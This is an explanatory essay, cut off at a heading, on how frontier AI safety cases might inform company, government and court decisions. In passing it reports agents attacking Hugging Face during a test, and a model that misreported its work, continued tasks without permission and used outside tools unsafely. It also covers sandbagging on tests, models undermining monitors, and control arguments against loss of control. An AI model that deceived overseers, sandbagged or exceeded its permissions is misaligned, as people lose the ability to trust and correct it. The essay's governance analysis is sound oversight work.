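# The regulatory roles proposed for frontier AI safety cases in 2023 and 2024

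## What a safety case is and which decisions it can inform

A safety case is a document in which a system's developer or operator argues step by step, from evidence, that the system is safe enough to use in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil installations write them, usually because a regulator must approve one before licensing the site. In 2023 and 2024, researchers, campaigners, companies and officials proposed that developers of frontier AI do the same. Frontier AI means general-purpose systems, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, that match or exceed the most capable ones in existence. The proposals were fairly similar on what the document should contain, but differed much more on who should read it and what should happen if the reader is not convinced.

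Two papers from 2024 largely shaped the current idea of a safety case in AI. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) worked out which arguments a developer could make. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), published seven months later, described the safety case document and its possible uses. Buhl, Sett and their colleagues were all at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation.

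Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts. The scope describes the system and the conditions of its use. The objectives are the requirements the system must meet to count as safe enough. The evidence can include test results, expert judgements, mathematical models and records of procedures. The arguments explain why this evidence gives good reason to think that the system meets the objectives. The burden of proof lies on the developer, so a reader assumes that the system is unsafe until given a convincing argument that it is safe.

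### The GovAI sketch

Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for a hypothetical language model. The model has a trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and took 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. Anyone with a free online account can use it through an API, which passes requests to the model on the developer's servers. A second AI system monitors the traffic and flags suspected misuse to a member of staff. The safety case's scope includes all these details and the conditions under which its argument stops being valid. The developer allows for a year of expected improvement in prompts and in the software that people build around the model, and for additional training that uses more than a tenth of the original computation. Once the model exceeds that allowance, the developer has to write a new safety case.

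The objective is a risk threshold, a level of risk that the system must not exceed. Here the developer must show that the model has a yearly probability below 10^-7, or one in ten million, of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. The developer makes an inability argument, that the model is safe because it could not cause serious harm even if it tried. It divides this claim into smaller ones, each about a dangerous capability with a red line. As evidence, the developer supplies a report on how it identified the risks, the results of consulting experts on where the red lines should be, the evaluation results and the script that produced them, a report from outside testers, and a forecast of how much later enhancements could add to the model's abilities.

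Clymer and colleagues set out the premises of an inability argument. A red team, a group whose job is to think like an attacker, lists the ways in which users or the model could cause a disaster if nothing restricted them. It then devises simpler proxy tasks, chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out the plans. The model must fail these tasks even after engineers have trained it specifically to succeed. The argument also assumes that this training brings out whatever ability the model has, that the model will not gain the ability while it is in use, and that the red team is roughly as good at finding dangerous strategies as the users and AI systems it stands in for. Clymer and colleagues expect trouble with the last assumption, because someone outside may combine the model with software that the red team never thought of. The year's allowance in the GovAI sketch is one attempt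 to deal with this problem.

The sketch's argument does not establish its numerical objective. Nobody can confirm a rate of one in ten million a year by watching a system run. By the usual statistical rule of thumb, *n* years without a disaster support an upper limit of about 3/*n* per year at 95% confidence, so the developer would need some thirty million years without one. The figure has to come from reasoning about capabilities instead, and a list of proxy tasks the system failed does not by itself yield 10^-7 or any other probability. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch as an illustration and do not claim that a case built this way would be sound, even for near-term systems. They expect early safety cases to use looser objectives, such as a qualitative statement that the risk is acceptable or a limit on capabilities as a stand-in for a limit on risk.

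The two papers also give different figures for tolerable risk. Clymer and colleagues use the example of a 0.1% chance of catastrophe per deployment window, the period for which the developer seeks approval. For a one-year window, that is ten thousand times more permissive than the GovAI figure, although the papers define the harm somewhat differently. Both figures are examples, not recommendations, but the gap between them gives some idea of how much the meaning of "safe enough" depends on whoever sets the objective.

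### Who writes, who checks and who decides

Usually, the developer writes a safety case, a reviewer checks it, and a decision-maker acts on it. The reviewer must decide whether the smaller claims, if true, imply that the system meets the objective, and then whether the evidence supports those claims. Reviewers can also rerun selected tests. The reviewer may be another team inside the company, an outside auditor or a regulator. The decision-maker may be the company's board or a regulator, and in some industries a regulator does both jobs. Clymer and colleagues propose that the reviewer also read a risk case, in which independent experts argue that the system is not safe enough.

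In a recent example, all three steps take place inside one company. In September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for good results. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, the guidelines call for a safety case before a frontier training run and for several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, to review it. Each of them should be able to veto the run. OpenAI described safety cases at the time as an "aspirational north star" (quoted in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*) and acknowledged the difficulty of making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) was listing safety cases among the new processes the company had introduced.

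As the example shows, a safety case can inform decisions other than release. In other industries, people use safety cases to decide whether to build, buy or license something, as well as whether to put it into service. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning in August 2026 while it tested its safeguards and looked for more evidence that its models behave as intended. A safety case could inform that kind of decision too. It can also matter after a launch. Buhl and colleagues want developers to revise the document at intervals and whenever something undermines it, such as a new jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's refusals). Clymer and colleagues want auditors to keep checking whether the argument still holds and to withdraw approval if it does not.

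### Why test results and checklists are not enough

Suppose a developer gives a regulator two hundred pages of test results. She can see how the model did on those tests, but not whether they were the right tests, whether a determined user could get more out of the model than the testers did, or how bad a result would have had to be before the developer changed its plans. A completed checklist would also be inadequate, because it would show that the developer followed certain practices but not whether they reduced the risk enough.

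In a safety case, the developer has to claim that the risk is acceptable and explain why the information presented is sufficient to support that claim. This puts assumptions that would otherwise go unstated in writing, where a reviewer can challenge them. If a safeguard later fails, a reader can trace which claims depended on it. Two people who disagree about whether a model is safe can at least identify the premise they disagree about.

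In practice, writers do not always supply the argument. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), who come to AI from safety engineering, point in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* to a published template that gives evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, but no reasoning to connect the two. They also respond to Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who thinks the format harms people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that in industries that know how to use safety cases, the purpose of a safety case is to collect evidence about risk throughout development. That seems a fair description of good practice, but it does not fully answer Greenblatt's objection. A developer that wants to release a product has a reason to write a persuasive argument whether or not the evidence supports it, so much depends on the reviewer.

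### Safety frameworks and capability evaluations

AI companies already produce capability evaluations and safety frameworks, both of which are easy to confuse with safety cases. A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do a specific dangerous task, such as breaking into a computer network. A safety framework is a developer's standing policy for assessing and reducing the risks of all its frontier systems. The research organisation METR introduced the concept of such a policy in 2023, and a first pilot followed that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

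OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities, "High" and "Critical". A model that reaches High in cybersecurity, for example, must have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk before OpenAI deploys it. At Critical, safeguards are also required during development. Capability evaluations help the company judge which threshold a model has reached, and the framework sets out in advance what the company must then do. Neither the evaluations nor the framework is an argument that a particular model, with its safeguards and users, is safe enough.

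A developer can base that argument on its framework by showing that the model stays below the thresholds or that the promised safeguards are in place. Buhl and colleagues insist that the developer must also justify the framework itself by giving good reasons to believe that a model below the threshold poses no unacceptable risk. A developer can keep every promise in its framework without having such reasons.

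The UK AI Safety Institute (AISI), renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025, is a government body that tests and studies advanced AI. In 2024 it held that arguments from capability evaluations were enough for certain severe risks, including irreversible loss of human control, because existing models lacked the necessary abilities. AISI expected more capable models to need other arguments, and cybersecurity seems to have reached that point. In August 2026 OpenAI said that its Astra models may have a critical level of cyber capability, and a developer can hardly argue that such a model is safe because it is unable to do damage.

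The developer would have to use the other kinds of argument that Clymer and colleagues describe. In a control argument, the developer claims that outside restrictions, such as monitoring, prevent the harm. In a trustworthiness argument, it claims that the model reliably behaves as intended even though the model could do otherwise. In a deference argument, it relies on the verdict of other AI systems that have themselves been judged trustworthy. Buhl and colleagues warned in 2024 that there were no well-established methods for supporting any of these arguments.

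### Where the method came from

According to Feakins and colleagues, Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965. In the rest of the energy sector, and in petrochemicals and transport, safety had traditionally meant following specific product design rules. A series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s made people doubt that approach, because a company could satisfy the rules without assessing the safety of its whole system. As an alternative, safety cases spread to offshore and onshore installations and to defence. The UK Ministry of Defence requires one for all the equipment it buys, and AISI took its definition of a safety case from one of the ministry's standards.

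By 2023, researchers were calling on AI developers to provide evidence that their systems were safe, but without specifying what that evidence should look like. Clymer and colleagues quote an influential paper from that year, which called for assessments "informed by evaluations of dangerous capabilities and controllability", and a California bill that used the phrase "positive safety determination". They used safety cases to explain what would satisfy such demands. AISI liked the flexibility of safety cases because the field moves quickly and developers take different approaches, and each developer could fit the argument to its own system. Whether regulators should prefer this flexibility to fixed rules is a separate dispute. AISI did not think anyone could yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2024, so it planned safety case sketches, which are partial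 or hypothetical cases written for research.

Feakins and colleagues doubt that AI safety cases have borrowed enough from established practice in other industries. In those industries, engineers begin the safety case when they begin the design and maintain it until they retire the system. Much of the AI literature focuses on deployment and, in Feakins and colleagues' reading, treats a model as safe because its developer has looked for problems and found none. They observe that aircraft engines are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that testing is only one part of the argument. If the reason for using safety cases is their record in other industries, that record does not justify a version that leaves out the practices behind it.

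The criticism applies more to Clymer and colleagues, who say they focus on deployment decisions, than to Buhl and colleagues, who tell developers to start the safety case while still planning a training run. Buhl and colleagues also concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although practitioners mostly consider them effective. Critics have long complained that safety cases give false assurance.

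### The proposed roles

A safety case can serve different purposes depending on who receives it. A company's board can act on a weak safety case only by changing the company's own plans. Under licensing, where an activity is unlawful until a regulator approves it, a weak case stops the activity. The table is ordered roughly from least to most legal force, ending with the courts, which usually step in only after harm.

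| Role | Who reads the safety case | When | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own decisions | Internal reviewers, then senior management or the board | Before a release or another major step | Management delays, changes or drops the plan, if it chooses to |
| Voluntary sharing | Staff of a government safety institute | When the developer offers it, ideally before release | The institute can criticise; the developer may go ahead |
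| Compulsory reporting | A government office with a legal right to the information | At the time the law sets, for example on deployment | The government learns of the weakness but cannot block release on that ground |
| Compliance check | A regulator that enforces a duty to manage risk | Before or after release | The regulator can find a breach and use its powers, such as fines or orders |
| Approval before deployment | A licensing regulator | Before release | Release is unlawful |
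| Approval before training | A licensing regulator | Before a large training run begins | The run is unlawful |
| Evidence in court | A judge or jury, with help from expert witnesses | Usually after harm and a lawsuit | It counts against the developer's claim to have taken reasonable care, and may help a claimant win damages |

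## Safety cases as an input to developers' own deployment decisions

Developers can start writing safety cases without waiting for a law. Buhl and colleagues recommend that they do so as part of self-regulation, which they define as companies' internal policies, voluntary commitments and industry-wide guidelines. Senior managers already have to decide whether a training run or a release carries too much risk. Under the proposal, they would consult a safety case that someone other than its writers had checked.

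### The internal procedure

A designated team begins the safety case while the developer is still planning the training run. The team can only sketch its intended argument at that stage, but the sketch helps engineers plan their work. If the argument will depend on the model refusing to help with biological weapons, for example, the engineers know that they may have to filter the training data or train the model to refuse, and which records to keep as evidence. If the team cannot sketch an argument at all, the developer has found a gap in its safety work early enough to address it.

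Once the model exists, the team completes the case and hands it to a separate internal review team. If the reviewers approve the case, it goes to the company's leadership, who decide whether to deploy the model. Buhl and colleagues want different parts of the organisation to write the case, review it and try to find flaws in it. They suggest dividing the work according to the Three Lines Model, a common scheme in corporate risk management. Usually, the people who build a product manage its risks, a specialist risk team challenges them, and internal auditors check the work of both for the board.

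After release, the developer compares the safety case with what happens in use. Suppose the argument relied on the model refusing 99% of dangerous requests, and the developer later finds from the logs that it refuses 90%. The developer would have to find every claim that relied on the higher figure and work out whether the other safeguards still support the conclusion. Buhl and colleagues want developers to choose indicators such as the refusal rate in advance.

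The safety case serves three purposes in this procedure. It informs major decisions, such as whether to start a training run or release a model. The development team can also use it throughout the system's life to judge how safe the system is and what safeguards to add. Finally, it can build trust among outsiders, including governments, users and businesses that build products on the model. Many aerospace and self-driving car companies use safety cases for all three purposes, according to Buhl and colleagues.

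These purposes may conflict, because engineers need a document that records every doubt about the system, whereas a company that wants to reassure its customers has a reason to leave some out. Buhl and colleagues suggest that developers share redacted versions with other companies, researchers and the public. Developers could then keep a fuller version for themselves, but outsiders would have to trust the company's choice of what to remove.

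Buhl and colleagues identify two kinds of cost. The first is the cost of managing risk well enough to support a safety case. They point out that this is an extra cost only for developers that fall short of a reasonably high standard, and that many developers have already promised to meet such a standard. The second is the cost of keeping records and organising them into an argument, which templates and shared guidance could reduce. Neither includes the cost of postponing a launch when the case is not good enough, which a company in a close race would probably care about most.

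Buhl and colleagues' most demanding recommendation is that developers commit not to deploy future generations of models until a safety case has passed internal review. They add that developers could consider making the same commitment for the next generation, because its capabilities are uncertain. This is in slight tension with their warning that decision-makers should not rely on safety cases until the methods are more robust. The two are compatible if passing review is necessary but not sufficient for release, so that a board could still refuse to release a model whose case had passed. Buhl and colleagues think a developer should not deploy a very dangerous model if nobody knows how to write an adequate safety case for it, and a company that makes the commitment accepts this in advance.

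### What Anthropic and Google DeepMind had written by 2024

When Buhl and colleagues published their paper, four companies had safety frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun to use the language of safety cases, but for different situations.

Anthropic organised its policy around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), numbered sets of safeguards for increasingly dangerous capabilities. In October 2024 it stopped relying on tests fixed in advance and instead required an "affirmative case" that a model was sufficiently far from the capabilities that would call for stronger safeguards. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and the best tests changed so often that it was impractical for the board to approve them beforehand. Anthropic collected the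 evidence in Capability Reports and Safeguards Reports, an approach it said was inspired by safety case methods. If it could not make the affirmative case, it would have to strengthen the safeguards. Because it had also committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, a failed case could stop a release if the stronger safeguards were not ready.

This kind of argument would be much harder to make at ASL-4. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic described a hypothetical model that had triggered the ASL-4 evaluations. Its developers could not rule out that it was able to cause a catastrophe, deliberately underperform on capability tests, or undermine the systems monitoring it. An affirmative case for such a model would have to explain why it would not cause a catastrophe even if it could.

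Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024) included a "safety case with red team validation" among its levels of deployment protection for models that already had a dangerous capability. The company would use the safety case to set a target for how well its safeguards had to resist attack, based on the capability and how people would use the model. It would deploy the model only after showing that the safeguards met the target. In February 2025 Google DeepMind moved closer to the GovAI procedure. For models that reached one of its critical capability levels, general release now required a corporate governance body to find the safety case adequate, and the company would update the case afterwards. A revision in September 2025 extended safety case reviews to some large-scale deployments inside the company.

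### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies also promised governments at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 that they would publish safety frameworks. They agreed to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. METR recorded four later signatories, and counted twelve companies with published policies by March 2025.

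Benjamin Hilton and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argued in *Safety Cases: A Scalable Approach to Frontier AI Safety* (2025) that writing and reviewing safety cases would substantially help companies keep many of these commitments. For example, a company that has promised to stay below a threshold needs some way to establish that a particular model does so, given its safeguards and users. Hilton and colleagues present the safety case as a document for decision-makers, such as boards and customers, and it does not require a regulator.

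A company could base its deployment decisions on safety cases and still choose a lenient risk threshold. Under the Seoul commitments, companies set their own thresholds, although they were supposed to take outside views into account. A safety case can help show whether a company has stayed within its threshold, but it does not make the threshold stricter.

### Whether a company can judge its own case

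When a safety case is used only internally, the developer chooses the objective, employs both the writers and the reviewers, and decides whether to deploy the model. It also earns the revenue if the model goes on sale. Critics object that a company in this position will lower its safety standard when a competitor is about to overtake it.

A developer can lower the standard for its own safety case without anyone lying. A reviewer may accept a weaker test because a better one would take two months. A manager may decide that a safeguard planned for the spring is not essential to a launch in January. The company can also change which harms count as serious. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. That definition may be sensible, but OpenAI can revise it.

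Buhl and colleagues argue that errors and confirmation bias can badly affect safety cases unless a capable body reviews them. They draw on experience in other industries, including the official review of the loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. They say that using safety cases may be inadvisable if developers do not solve such problems.

One reply is to have different people write and review the safety case, as in the procedure above. A reviewer who did not write the argument is more likely to notice a missing premise in it and has less reason to defend the argument. But independent reviewers may be less well placed to judge the case. Buhl and colleagues compare an ethics board, which may lack time and practical experience with frontier models, with an internal safety team, which has the expertise but is less independent. Separating the roles also does little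 about pressure from company leadership, because writers and reviewers usually answer to the same chief executive, even if they work in different departments.

Another reply is to bring in outsiders, who could supply some of the evidence, answer specific questions, such as whether they can reproduce a test result, or review the whole case for the board. Buhl and colleagues regard this as a goal for a mature system and do not think developers should wait for it. The value of an outside review depends on who chooses and pays the reviewer, what the reviewer may read, and whether the review is finished before the company decides whether to deploy.

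A company can also publish its safety cases. Researchers could then criticise the argument and point out if the company later accepted weaker evidence for a more capable model. Publication therefore makes lowering its standards more damaging to the company's reputation. But neither publishing a safety case nor sharing it with a government safety institute gives anyone outside the company the power to stop a release. For this reason, campaigners who wanted compulsory approval considered voluntary policies inadequate.

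### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, introduced Risk Reports. It also dropped the company's earlier pledge that, whatever its competitors did, it would hold back its models whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.4, effective from July, has the same basic design.

A Risk Report resembles a safety case in many respects, including how it is prepared. Anthropic describes how its models could cause a catastrophe, the evidence about what they can do, and the safeguards. For each threat, it estimates the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. The company's experts draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in the method and gaps in the analysis. Their approval is not required, unlike that of the review team in the GovAI procedure. The chief executive and an official called the Responsible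 Scaling Officer make the final decision, then send the report and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.

A larger difference is that a safety case ends with the claim that a system is safe enough, while in a Risk Report Anthropic explains whether the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic says it will acknowledge when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms. It may also argue that its models add relatively little to the dangers that other companies' models already create. If this marginal risk argument plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Trust must both approve the report, but they do not have to find that the model is safe in absolute terms.

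The timing also differs, because Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months instead of one for each release. When it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed, it publishes a separate analysis. If it concludes that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds, it has 30 days to publish one, so employees may already be using the model before the public can read about its risks.

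Anthropic still promises to delay development or deployment in some circumstances, but mainly for models it calls "highly capable". These are models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or that seem to be causing a dramatic acceleration in AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will stop waiting if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make such an argument, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

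If a careless competitor is two months behind, neither promise applies. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider a pause in cases its promises do not cover, but it is not obliged to pause. This is also when competition puts the most pressure on a company to lower its standards.

Anthropic explains that the total risk depends on what all developers do. If it stopped while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the more careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It now recommends that every developer make strong arguments for safety, but says it cannot promise to follow all its recommendations alone. Ideally, it says, third parties would decide which developers must make such arguments and whether those arguments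 are adequate.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the Anthropic employee who led the rewrite defends it, partly by arguing that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. The employee also accepts that people could easily have read the earlier policy as a promise to pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. The blogger thezvi is much harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, saying the company broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* cautiously supports Anthropic. It argues that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments the company would not follow in practice, but that the overall effect will depend on how Anthropic carries out the policy and how other companies react.

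A promise that a company will abandon under pressure gives outsiders false confidence, and it may be better for them to learn of the change before an emergency. But the episode is also fairly strong evidence for the self-judging objection. Anthropic had made a commitment much like the one GovAI recommends, then changed it because of what competitors might do. The collective action argument may be correct, though every leading developer could make it at once, each believing itself to be one of the careful ones.

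### How far outside review goes at Anthropic

Anthropic has adopted versions of all three replies to the objection. It publishes its Risk Reports with redactions and discloses where it made them. It gives the full text to at least 200 employees, lets staff report breaches of the policy anonymously, and does not use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. About once a year, it commissions an outside check on whether it has followed its own procedures, but the check does not cover whether its decisions were right.

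Anthropic's rules for external reviewers of the reports are quite strict. A reviewing organisation may have no financial interest in Anthropic and should not depend for its income on work with Anthropic and similar companies. Individual reviewers may not have close personal relationships with anyone who works at Anthropic. The Trust must approve the choice of reviewer. Reviewers receive an almost unredacted report, and Anthropic asks them to publish their findings, including any disagreement with the report's main claims or redactions.

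However, the full process is compulsory only if a report covers a highly capable model and is so heavily redacted that readers could not meaningfully judge the company's conclusions. Since April 2026 the Trust can also request a review, which may be public or private. In the standard process, reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and have 30 days to comment. By then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer may already have approved it. Anthropic says it will try to have the external review finished before the board and the Trust consider a report, and may require this later. Until it does, outside reviewers may comment too late to influence a bad decision, though their criticism can still embarrass the company.

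### OpenAI's move from deployment to training

OpenAI turned to safety cases after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. Its September guidelines for reinforcement learning, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, call for structured safety documentation that would ideally amount to a safety case. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents where a model behaved in ways its developers did not intend.

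The Indian Express reported that they do not cover deployment, either inside the company or to customers. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and GovAI had concentrated on whether to use or release a finished model. OpenAI's agents had caused harm before the company released the model they ran on, so a safety case written shortly before the launch would have come too late.

The guidelines indicate what evidence a training case might contain. A developer should avoid rewarding a model for cheating on its tasks. It should track how often the model recognises that it is being tested, and set limits that block further progress when exceeded. It should use versions of the model from the current run to attack its own sandboxes, the closed environments in which models train. It should keep tamper-proof records of the agents' actions, and run a live monitor that can alert staff and pause the run automatically.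 The developer would still have to argue that these practices are enough for a particular model, for example by estimating how many dangerous actions the monitor would miss.

By November OpenAI had described a broader process with three stages: research, use by its own employees, and release to outsiders. A model must pass a safety review to move to the next stage. At each stage the company considers whether its protections together are sufficient for what the model can do and what it has access to. During research it relies heavily on containment, because it cannot yet be confident of the model's behaviour. It relies more on good behaviour as the model gains wider access. OpenAI says that the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, may review its judgements and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them, which leaves open how often either will do so.

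One decision from this period counts against the strongest version of the self-judging objection. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, its next planned frontier model, after internal tests, without a regulator having to intervene. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, continued tasks without asking users for permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools when this might be unsafe. thezvi thought the cancellation left Anthropic in a strong position.

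However, OpenAI may also have had a commercial reason to cancel the release. Sam Altman, its chief executive, described the decision as fairly normal because the model would not have been good for users. A company has ordinary business reasons not to sell an assistant that lies about its work. A model that customers love but whose safety case has a gap would be a harder test. The reported reasons for the cancellation were also test results, so it is better evidence that internal testing can stop a release than that safety cases can.

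Some people who worked on safety at OpenAI doubt that better documents will be enough. David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that accompanied its major launches, resigned in 2026. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he said that the companies were not nearly careful enough and that the problem lay in their culture, deeper than specific rules or new laws. He is only one witness and he left in protest, but his job was close to that of a safety case writer, and his criticism applies to every version of the internal procedure. Even if the writers describe a risk accurately and the reviewers agree with them, the decision still belongs to managers who may be used to going ahead.

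Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a joint organisation to set safety standards, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to form by early 2027. It could give reviewers a common standard to apply, so that each company would not have to write its own and would find it harder to weaken the standard alone. However, the founding companies would be setting standards for their own models and could still agree to weaken those standards.

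## Voluntary sharing of safety cases with the UK AI Safety Institute

A developer that has written a safety case for its own board could also show it to a government. In Britain, the obvious recipient from November 2023 was AISI. At the Bletchley Park summit that month, nine leading AI companies agreed to work with governments to test their next models before and after release. *AI Safety Institute*, by AISI's chair (Hogarth, 2024), reports that AISI had begun testing unreleased models by February 2024.

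AISI's 2024 programme on safety cases was about research, mostly on sketches of safety cases for systems that nobody had built yet. AISI did not propose that companies hand over their safety cases along with their models, but two months after the programme was announced, GovAI proposed that developers give real safety cases to governments.

### AISI's research programme

Geoffrey Irving, an AISI research director who had led a safety team at Google DeepMind, announced the programme in August 2024 in a post called *Safety cases at AISI*. The programme concentrated on the risks of losing control of AI systems and the risks from highly autonomous systems. AISI wanted to be a hub for other people's research as well as its own. Its staff would work out possible structures for safety cases and sketch safety cases for particular safety methods. They would also advise companies, civil society groups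 and research laboratories, and run forums where they could discuss their work. They would review sketches informally and try to find flaws in the arguments, to identify questions that needed more research.

AISI first worked with two frontier AI companies, which it did not name, and several research organisations. Apollo Research worked on evaluations of a model's internal workings, and Redwood Research worked on control arguments and the threats they must address. GovAI studied the types of evidence a safety case could use. Another organisation, also unnamed, worked on automated AI safety.

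AISI wanted the sketches to be detailed, even if the writers had to guess many of the details. In a control argument, for example, a red team tries to defeat the restrictions on a model and fails. The writers have to specify where the model runs, which restrictions apply, and whether the red team may keep refining a jailbreak until it works, so that critics can object to particular choices. They also have to argue that the red team was capable and had good reason to try, because otherwise its failure isn't evidence of safety. A sketch this detailed may not apply to anyone else's system, and AISI expected to need more general templates as well.

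AISI planned to publish the sketches where possible, so that companies, academics and campaigners could inspect and build on them. For more sensitive collaborations, it would arrange for people with different expertise to examine the work, then publish the parts that were more widely useful. This arrangement was for research partners, and AISI did not offer companies a confidential channel for submitting safety cases for their products. It also thought that nobody could yet write a full safety case for much more advanced models.

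### The cyber inability template

In December 2024 AISI and GovAI published a template for an inability argument about cyberattacks. AISI describes the method in *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*. The developer first divides the total cyber risk into risk models, each with an attacker, a way of causing harm and a target. In one example, the AI system helps someone without technical expertise find and exploit software flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer then argues that it only needs to consider the easiest risk models, because a system that cannot help with those is very unlikely to help with harder ones.

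Next, the developer chooses proxy tasks for each remaining risk model. These are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Experts can judge whether the exercises adequately represent real attacks, or the developer can run experiments to establish a baseline. Finally, the developer tests the AI model, either automatically, with or without human oversight, or by measuring how much the model helps people. The developer must also explain why the tests are sufficient, for example with evidence that the model was not deliberately underperforming (sandbagging) and that the testers tried hard enough to bring out its abilities.

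The argument depends heavily on the step about easy risk models, which rests on the assumption that attacks get harder for an AI system in roughly the order the developer expects. Language models are sometimes good at tasks people find difficult and bad at tasks people find easy, so the developer would need evidence for that order.

AISI called the template a proof of concept. It covers only part of what a full safety case would need and omits, for instance, whether the company has a good safety culture and properly trained staff. It also does not set a threshold for how much capability is too much. AISI warned that the argument becomes less convincing as a model's results approach the developer's chosen threshold, because small doubts about the tests begin to matter. The developer would then have to argue that its safeguards prevent misuse. That argument usually still includes an inability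 claim, because the developer has to show that the model could not cause the harm of its own accord.

AISI asked organisations to try the template on real systems and offered to work with any that did. It offered to help developers write safety cases but did not suggest that it would approve or reject them. Its advice of February 2025 was also about helping developers apply their own safety frameworks. AISI's list of its safety case research from 2025 includes sketches of a control argument and of an argument based on debate between AI systems, and an example of a safety case for safeguards against misuse. It does not include a developer's safety case for an actual product.

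### GovAI's proposal

Buhl and colleagues recommended in October 2024 that developers share their safety cases with governments, and named AI safety institutes as suitable recipients. They proposed that governments first secure voluntary commitments from the companies, then sign memorandums of understanding with them and set up a platform for receiving the documents securely. They suggested that governments consider giving feedback only in the longer term.

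The delay makes sense if the institute does not yet know how to review a safety case. Reviewers need to understand both frontier models and risk assessment, and Buhl and colleagues say governments may have to pay unusually high salaries to attract them. Reading real safety cases would give the staff practice. Buhl and colleagues also suggest creating provisional review bodies that mainly give advice at first and receive decision-making powers later. In the meantime, though, a developer that shared its safety cases would risk a leak and get little in return, except perhaps some goodwill and a chance to influence what the government later expects.

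AISI would also have needed a broader range of reviewers. It first hired machine learning researchers for its safety case work, though it was also talking to system safety specialists. Those specialists might have noticed the departures from established practice that Feakins and colleagues criticise.

A memorandum would presumably have to specify what the developer sends, when, and who may read it, though Buhl and colleagues do not say what it should contain. Because a full safety case contains technical details of the model as well as the argument, a few staff members might read the whole document, while outside experts saw only the parts they could help with. For example, a virologist could judge whether a proxy task resembles the difficult part of making a weapon without knowing how the company trained the model.

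AISI would have an advantage over most readers of a safety case, because it often tests the models itself. Suppose a developer argues that its model is safe partly because hired testers spent 500 hours trying to get past its biological safeguards and failed, but AISI's own testers then succeed in two days. AISI can use the safety case to show that a premise of the developer's argument for release is false. The developer then has to explain why its conclusion still holds, whereas without a safety case it might dismiss the jailbreak as a minor fault.

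### What the institute can do with a weak case

If AISI finds a weakness in a safety case, it can tell the developer and suggest a remedy or a delay. It can also warn ministers and, if its agreement with the developer allows, publish its criticism. But the developer can release the model anyway, and may share less next time if it dislikes the criticism.

Persuasion probably works best when the problem is easy to fix. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AISI has identified dozens of vulnerabilities by testing frontier models before release. A company would normally want to know about these, since an attacker might find them later. It would have much less reason to welcome a finding that the central argument of its safety case is unsound and would take six months of research to repair. AISI cannot block a release, and it would most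 need that power in this situation.

AISI has influence over the government. In December 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked AISI to publish its letter briefing him on the growing risks from AI. A few days earlier, he had questioned the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind about those risks. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. An executive may take a weakness in a safety case more seriously if the prime minister might raise it, although the company still makes the decision.

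### Confidentiality and public scrutiny

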